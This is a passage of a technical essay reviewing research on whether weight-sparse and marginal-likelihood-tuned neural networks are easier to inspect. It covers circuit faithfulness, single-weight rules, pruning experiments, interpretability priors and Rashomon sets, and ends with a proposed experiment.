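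They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' signals at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

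Capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that no short description captures, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a person could read every connection, the whole circuit for a complex behaviour could be too large to follow without automated help.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit helps an inspector only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

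Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search presumably assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

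The most worrying test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun depends on the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Someone who relied on one of those circuits to understand the model would have learned a rule that the model doesn't follow.

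Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may be more faithful. But using averages gave circuits of around 100 nodes for the simple choice between "he" and "she". Drori concludes that the search method is at fault and that the results are only weak evidence about sparse training itself. The results still cast some doubt on the 16-fold reduction, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a search that also requires the circuit to behave like the full model. Gao and colleagues also say that confidence in their circuits will ultimately need stricter tests.

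### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights instead of searching for circuits. It tests whether a short rule can identify the text on which a weight matters. The researchers delete one weight, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model propose up to 100 rules that describe those positions. Each rule is a small program, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

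Two measurements test a rule. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{del}}$ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{del}} - L_0}$$

The second measurement, the inverse, uses the same formula but with the weight present only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and it must reach 0.75.

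Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.75. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25, and the rule just passes. A rule that applies everywhere would have perfect recovery, so the researchers also reject any rule that covers more than half of the text.

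Because a rule might fit only the text it was drawn from, they retested each one on fresh text. To count towards the strictest rate, called robust, a rule needs a good average score over ten further samples, with little enough variation to rule out luck. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. Pythia 70M is a small language model trained on general text.

| Model | Original text | Fresh text | Robust |
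|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Part of the gap arises because deleting one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise can hide the effect, and a rule can't pass without a stable effect to explain. The sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. Changing the language model that proposed the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the models' ranking.

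The study also argues that the great majority of weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but that figure includes weights that are zero. Although knowing that two units aren't connected is useful to an inspector, at least 85% of the weights that have an effect failed the robust test. Some of these may have explanations that the rules can't express, since nearly all the rules concern one word or its immediate neighbours, and none could describe a condition such as being inside an open string.

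Above all, the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. An inspector can know that a weight affects the model's predictions around the word "import" without knowing which predictions it raises or how it interacts with other weights.

### A simple solution that nobody intended

A readable network can also do the wrong thing. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a preference for simplicity may itself lead to this. They imagine a developer whose training data reflect a long and detailed specification, full of exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A crude rule that satisfies the specification on most examples could be much simpler than the intended behaviour. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favours the crude rule, as it favoured the simple region in the earlier example, as long as

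$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{crude}}}{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{intended}}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $L$ is the average loss and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose the intended solution's learning coefficient is 25 larger than the crude rule's. If the crude rule fails on one example in 1,000, and each failure adds 1 to the loss, the average losses differ by 0.001. The posterior then favours the crude rule up to about 317,000 examples. The rarer the exceptions, the more examples are needed before the posterior favours the intended solution. If the training data contain no exceptions, adding more data strengthens the preference for the crude rule.

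The argument assumes that training behaves like the posterior, with more training steps playing the role of more data. The evidence for this is mixed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this assumption as a hypothesis, supported by a study in which transformers approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one. The argument also assumes that the intended behaviour is the more complex of the two, which is plausible for human values but not true in general. In modular addition, for example, the right answers come from the compact algorithm rather than the memorised table.

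The circuit for nested lists is a small, real example of the problem. Sparsity made a flaw in the model easy to find but did not stop the model from learning it. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on the list's depth. It averages over the preceding text, a shortcut that usually works but fails on long lists, as the first section described. Gao and colleagues also predicted from the circuit that stray brackets would fool the model. As predicted, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets.

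Pressure for small circuits might encourage such shortcuts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that methods for compressing trained networks, such as deleting weights or storing them less precisely, tend to give up some performance for lower complexity, which would make the problem worse. A tight limit on connections involves a similar trade. A rule that needs four connections fits within the limit more easily than an exact count that needs 40, and its loss may be only slightly higher if exceptions to the rule are rare.

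An inspector who can read a shortcut also has to recognise that it is one. This is easy for brackets, where everyone agrees on the right answer, but harder when the specification runs to thousands of pages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research. After finding a shortcut, the developer still has to remove it by changing the data, the architecture or the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this learning to write, and treat it as a separate research problem from learning to read.

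## Whether the marginal likelihood would choose the inspectable network

A developer who wants a readable network could compare two families of networks, one with mostly zero weights and one without that limit, and keep the family with the higher marginal likelihood. The sparse family is the natural candidate for readability, since Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in sparse models. Whether it has the higher marginal likelihood depends on the amount of data and on how much sparsity reduces accuracy.

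### Posterior odds for a sparse and a dense family

Bayes' theorem applies to families of networks just as it does to weights:

$$\frac{p(\text{sparse} \mid D)}{p(\text{dense} \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid \text{sparse})}{p(D \mid \text{dense})} \times \frac{p(\text{sparse})}{p(\text{dense})}$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of marginal likelihoods, and the second is the prior odds.

In this invented example, both families have 1,000,000 weights, but a sparse network can have at most 1,000 nonzero weights. The dense family's loss is 0.01 nats lower per example (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), and its learning coefficient is larger by 500. For $n$ examples, the free-energy formula gives a log ratio of the sparse family's marginal likelihood to the dense family's of about $500\log n - 0.01n$. If the two families have equal prior probability, this is also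 the log posterior odds in favour of the sparse family, which the table shows.

| Examples | Log odds, positions of the non-zero weights known | Log odds, positions learned from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | −3,400 |
| 50,000 | 4,900 | −3,000 |
| 670,000 | about 0 | −7,900 |
| 1,000,000 | −3,100 | −11,000 |
| 10,000,000 | −91,900 | −99,800 |

In the middle column, someone has fixed the positions of the 1,000 non-zero weights before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood then favours the sparse family only below about 670,000 examples. With 10 million examples, still preferring the sparse family would require prior odds in its favour of about $e^{92,000}$ to 1, a number with some 40,000 digits, and nobody could sincerely hold a belief that strong.

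The last column is more realistic, because a developer seldom knows in advance which connections a task needs. There are about $e^{7,900}$ ways to choose 1,000 weights out of 1,000,000. If the prior gives them all equal probability and only one fits the data, the log marginal likelihood falls by about 7,900 nats. This is more than the sparse family's largest advantage in the middle column, so the marginal likelihood never favours the sparse family in this example. The reduction would be smaller if many arrangements fitted equally well. Reordering the hidden units produces such arrangements, but it also raises the dense family's marginal likelihood.

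The conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves the early predictions out of the score, would help the sparse family even less. If it scores only the last 10% of the data, the term with the learning coefficients shrinks to about 53 nats, and the dense family scores higher from about 53,000 examples onward, even when the positions are known.

### If sparsity costs no accuracy

The dense family wins with large data sets only because of the 0.01-nat difference in loss. If the best sparse networks had the same loss as the best dense ones, the sparse family would win at any data set size, and its lead would grow with more data. If the positions were learned from the data, however, the sparse family would first have to make up the 7,900 nats, which would take about 7.3 million examples.

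Equal accuracy is plausible, since Gao and colleagues had a sparse model that matched a dense one on general code. This took extra computation, which doesn't affect the marginal likelihood, and extra width, which it penalises. In the invented example, giving the sparse family four times as many weights, with the same 1,000 non-zero, would add about 1,400 nats to the penalty for finding their positions.

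The losses would also have to match very closely. With 10 million examples, the marginal likelihood would reject the sparse family if its loss were more than 0.0008 nats higher with known positions, or about 0.00002 nats higher with learned positions. An engineer would consider two models equally good even if their losses differed by much more than this.

### Pruning guided by the marginal likelihood

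The nearest experiment comes from Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*. They used the marginal likelihood to train networks that would survive pruning, the removal of weights after training. All their priors were Gaussian, but they differed in how many precisions (inverse variances) the training could adjust:

- one for the whole network, as in ordinary weight decay
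- one per layer
- one per unit, where the precision for a weight is the product of the values for the two units it connects
- one per weight, which can mean millions

Training tuned the precisions with a Laplace estimate, as in Immer and colleagues' earlier work.

The Laplace estimate also supplies a rule for choosing which weights to remove. Dhahri and colleagues call it Optimal Posterior Damage, and it gives weight $i$ the score

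$$S_i = (h_i + \delta_i)\,w_i^2$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood and $\delta_i$ is the prior precision. Half of $S_i$ is the drop in log posterior density, under the Laplace approximation, when weight $i$ goes to zero and the others stay where they are. An older rule, Optimal Brain Damage, uses only $h_i$.

With one precision per weight and a diagonal approximation, the score has a simple meaning. Setting the derivative of the marginal likelihood with respect to $\delta_i$ to zero gives $w_i^2 = h_i/(\delta_i(h_i + \delta_i))$, so once the prior has settled,

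$$S_i = \frac{h_i}{\delta_i}$$

This ratio compares the information about a weight in the data with the information in the prior. In the earlier example with ten measurements, the measurement of 3.0 gives a score of 8 and the measurement of 1.2 gives 0.44, so the rule would remove the weight measured at 1.2 first.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after pruning. "Tuned" networks had one precision per weight. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.

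| Training | Pruning rule | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Magnitude | 88.2 | 61.6 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
| Tuned | Magnitude | 91.6 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary | Posterior damage | 88.1 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 17.3 |
| Tuned | Posterior damage | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 66.3 |

Tuned networks did far better under either rule, so most of the gain comes from the training. Ordinary training is a weak baseline because it does nothing to prepare a network for pruning, but Dhahri and colleagues also report better results than with an L1 penalty whose strength they chose by careful search.

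The results for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST depend heavily on the kind of prior. All four rows use Optimal Posterior Damage.

| Prior | Curvature | 20% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 99.01 | 92.82 | 27.19 |
| One precision | Kronecker | 99.24 | 76.11 | 27.38 |
| One per layer | Kronecker | 99.25 | 95.90 | 28.16 |
| One per weight | Diagonal | 98.72 | 98.72 | 75.92 |

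Tuning a single precision made the network harder to prune than ordinary training did. Only a separate precision for each weight gave a network that lost no accuracy when 95% of its weights were removed. The guarantee on generalisation was useless for this kind of tuning, and the error was also slightly higher. With few weights removed, it was 1.28%, compared with 0.75% for one precision per layer. Dhahri and colleagues describe the accuracy of tuned and ordinary networks before pruning as comparable, which is fair, but the invented example shows that small differences in fit greatly affect the marginal likelihood.

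The experiment showed that the marginal likelihood made networks easier to prune, but not that it would choose a network people can inspect. Dhahri and colleagues set by hand what share of the weights to remove, so the marginal likelihood didn't choose a sparse network over a dense one. They compared priors by accuracy after pruning, so we don't know whether the marginal likelihood would have preferred a prior with a separate precision for each weight. They measured sparsity, accuracy, calibration and reductions in computation, but not whether people understood the pruned networks.

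High sparsity alone doesn't show that people can inspect a network. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, a tenth of the share kept by the ResNet whose accuracy had already fallen to 66.3%. Dhahri and colleagues also removed whole units and convolution channels, which cut computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20 with little loss of accuracy. Removing units helps a network run on a phone, but it could make the network harder to read because a shortage of units encourages superposition.

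No later study appears to have set a regulariser by the marginal likelihood and then measured how well people could inspect the result. Salem and Kim's work on image transformers comes closest. They describe the outcome as more interpretable, but their evidence is accuracy, related classification scores and the reliability of the predicted probabilities.

### A preference in the prior

A developer might want the sparse family even if it doesn't predict better, because readable networks are safer or easier to repair. There are three places to put that preference, and the prior is the traditional one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) describes several examples, including a prior on lists of if-then rules that favours short lists with short rules, and a neural network for clinical decisions with a prior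 that favours few inputs.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), people's behaviour determines the prior. Participants saw a model and an input and had to work out what the model would predict. If $t(x, M)$ is their average response time for input $x$ and model $M$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap, then

$$p(M) \propto \text{average over } x \text{ of } \max\left(0,\; t_{\max} - t(x, M)\right)$$

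With a cap of 60 seconds, a model that takes 20 seconds gets twice the prior probability of one that takes 40. Odds of 2 to 1 would be negligible next to the likelihood ratios in the invented example. The method works because Lage and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one that is nearly flat above an accuracy threshold. They first collected hundreds of models that passed the threshold, then looked for the one people found easiest. They call this a prior, but in effect it chooses among models that are all accurate enough.

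Their results also bear on how to measure readability. They ran the human tests on two data sets with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of questions. Response times fell over ten rounds, in each of which the search chose a new tree to test. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but at trees that used few features for predicting income from census data. A developer who fixed one of these measures in advance would therefore have been wrong on one of the data sets. The participants were machine learning researchers who never had to simulate a neural network.

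Afrabandpey and colleagues object to putting a preference for readable models in the prior. A prior is supposed to describe how the data arose, and the world isn't more likely to follow short rules because people like reading them. If the prior includes that preference, the posterior no longer describes what anyone believes, and its predictions can be less accurate. They illustrate this by fitting a regression tree of depth four, which can only produce a step function, to noisy points from a smooth curve. The tree followed the noise. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the points and fitted a second tree of the same depth to the Gaussian process. The second tree was just as easy to read and much closer to the true curve.

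The prior is an especially poor place to put a preference for readable networks if the marginal likelihood will tune it. Suppose a developer chooses a strong sparsity prior for readability, then adjusts its strength by empirical Bayes. If denser networks predict the data slightly better, the adjustment will weaken the prior, and with enough data it will remove the preference almost entirely. The procedure would be working correctly, because the marginal likelihood doesn't measure readability.

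### A preference in a separate penalty

The developer could instead choose the network that minimises

$$L(w) + \beta\,C(w)$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $C$ is a measure of the effort needed to read the network, such as circuit size, and $\beta$ is the extra loss the developer would accept to save one unit of effort. Suppose the dense network in the invented example needs 160 connections for a typical behaviour and the sparse one needs 10. The sparse network then wins whenever $\beta$ is above $0.01/150$, or about 0.00007 nats per connection, and the number of examples makes no difference.

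If we interpret this penalty as a log prior, it gets stronger as the data set grows, as does any fixed penalty on an average loss. This growth is impossible for a belief fixed in advance but normal for a preference, because someone who would accept a loss 0.01 nats higher per prediction to get a readable network has no reason to change their mind when more training data arrive.

Afrabandpey and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in their two-step method. The first step fits the most predictive model available, without regard to readability. The second step finds a simple model by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the first model's, plus a penalty on complexity. They report that this method gave more accurate trees than building a preference for readability into the prior, at the same level of readability.

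The two-step method has a weakness when applied to networks. If the developer deploys the original network and inspects the simple copy, the inspection may not show how the original works, because two models can give the same outputs by different means, as the two skull networks did. Deploying the copy instead avoids this problem, but nobody has a decision tree that can do tasks such as writing code.

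The developer has to choose $\beta$, because the marginal likelihood and cross-validation both measure prediction. Using either to choose $\beta$ would give a value at or near zero whenever greater readability reduces accuracy.

### A choice among models that predict almost equally well

A third possibility is to set a limit on the loss, collect models that meet it, and pick the most readable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models $f$ in a class with

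$$L(f) \le L(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Under this definition, two models that differ internally but make the same predictions count as different members. The set can therefore contain both skull networks, which is essential if the aim is to choose the tidy one.

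Semenova and colleagues measure the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the set's share of the whole class, optionally weighted by a prior. This ratio is closely related to the volume that defines the learning coefficient. It indicates whether a search for a readable model is likely to succeed, but it isn't a score for choosing a model.

Suppose 1% of a large class of models is in the Rashomon set. Then 459 models drawn at random will include at least one member with a probability of 99%. If the simple models in the class were spread out like a random sample, a few hundred of them would probably include an accurate one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random, but they argue that simple classes often approximate complex ones evenly enough for the conclusion to hold when the loss is smooth.

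The experiments used decision trees and polynomials on 52 public data sets. When the Rashomon set was large, most standard learning methods performed about equally well, and simple, accurate models existed. A developer can therefore check whether several standard methods perform about equally well before searching for the best simple model, which takes more effort.

Later work in this line of research explains why the sets are often large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise in the outcomes leads analysts to choose simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. For regression with a squared penalty, it proves that adding noise to the inputs increases the Rashomon ratio, because the noise acts as an additional squared penalty. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that accuracy and simplicity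 don't conflict at all when there is enough noise and simple functions can represent the complex ones well enough.

Many tasks for language models don't meet the noise condition. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise. Whether a program compiles is one such label. A simple model might still do well on such a task, but not because of noise.

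The methods for exploring Rashomon sets also began with small models. According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), earlier algorithms covered decision trees, sums of one-variable functions and simple risk scores, all for yes-or-no questions about tables of data. That paper extends the approach to image networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It argues that even a perfect explanation of a trained model describes only one arbitrary member of the set, because another training run might have produced an equally good model that works differently. It therefore restricts the set during training instead of explaining whichever member training finds.

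A tolerance on average loss can admit a model that fails in rare cases. In the earlier example from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the crude rule's average loss was only 0.001 higher, so a tolerance of 0.01 would admit it, and a preference for readable models would then probably select it. The developer should therefore set separate limits for the cases that matter most, even if they are rare.

| Place for the preference | Who sets its strength | Effect of more data | Main risk |
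|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | The developer, or the marginal likelihood | The likelihood overwhelms it | Distorted beliefs and predictions |
| Separate penalty | The developer | None, for a fixed $\beta$ | A poor measure of reading effort |
| Choice among nearly equal models | The developer, through the tolerance | None, for a fixed tolerance | Rare failures hidden in the average |

Choosing among nearly equal models by readability separates belief from preference most clearly. The prior can describe what the developer expects of the data, the marginal likelihood can tune it for that purpose, and readability enters only afterwards, with a stated increase in loss. A separate penalty can also keep belief and preference apart, provided that nobody later treats it as a prior and tunes it by the marginal likelihood. The penalty has the practical advantage of acting during training, whereas the other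 method works only if the candidates already include a readable network. For large networks, producing such a candidate may require sparse training anyway.

### An experiment that would test the whole argument

Each premise has its own experiments, on different networks and tasks. To test the argument as a whole, researchers would have to follow the same networks from the choice of prior to a person reading the result. The experiment could go as follows:

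1. Use small transformers without normalisation layers, and put the penalty in the loss, so that each regulariser corresponds to a definite prior. Choose tasks with a known correct rule, such as nested parentheses.
2. List about ten priors before training. They should include Gaussian priors with one width, one per layer and one per weight, as well as spike-and-slab priors with different expected shares of non-zero weights.
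3. Train several networks under each prior, on data sets of at least three sizes.
4. Estimate the marginal likelihood of each prior by two methods with different weaknesses, such as a Laplace estimate that is insensitive to rescaling and a variational bound. Record the ranking before anyone inspects a network.
5. Draw samples from the posterior under each prior, and check whether they follow the same rules as the trained networks.
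6. Find circuits at a fixed task loss, and test them on inputs that played no part in the search.
7. Give the networks to readers who don't know which prior produced them. Record how long each description takes, and how well other people can use it to predict the network's answers and mistakes on new inputs.

Existing tools cover some of these steps. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing connections, which lets researchers compare the sizes of different kinds of circuits. It also measures how faithful circuits are over a range of sizes, which avoids picking one size arbitrarily. One of its models was trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers could run their search on that model first to find out how many of the true connections the search recovers.

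The comparison needs two controls. The first is a prior chosen by validation loss. If that prior gives equally readable networks, the marginal likelihood contributes nothing to readability. The second is sparse training with a fixed number of connections, as Gao and colleagues did, which shows how readable the networks could have been. The researchers should also compare networks with similar test loss, for the same reason Gao and colleagues did.

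Varying the amount of data matters because, by the calculation at the start of this section, the marginal likelihood should increasingly favour denser families as the data set grows if sparsity reduces accuracy. The readers' preferences probably stay the same. The argument would need the two rankings to agree at every size, including the largest. If the posterior samples and the trained networks followed different rules, the argument would fail at the step from prior to training. If they followed the same rules but the readers did no better with the networks that the marginal likelihood favoured, it would fail at the step from simplicity to inspection.

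Reading the networks would be the largest part of the work. Ten priors, three data sizes and three networks for each combination make 90 networks. Gao and colleagues reported a pace of one researcher-day per circuit, so with two circuits per network, the reading alone would take one person about nine months. Lage and colleagues found that responses from online workers varied too much to be useful, and got steadier results from a few people who each worked through many models. Researchers could run a smaller version by starting from Dhahri and colleagues' published code, training networks under their four kinds of prior, pruning the networks to equal accuracy, and asking a handful of people to explain them.
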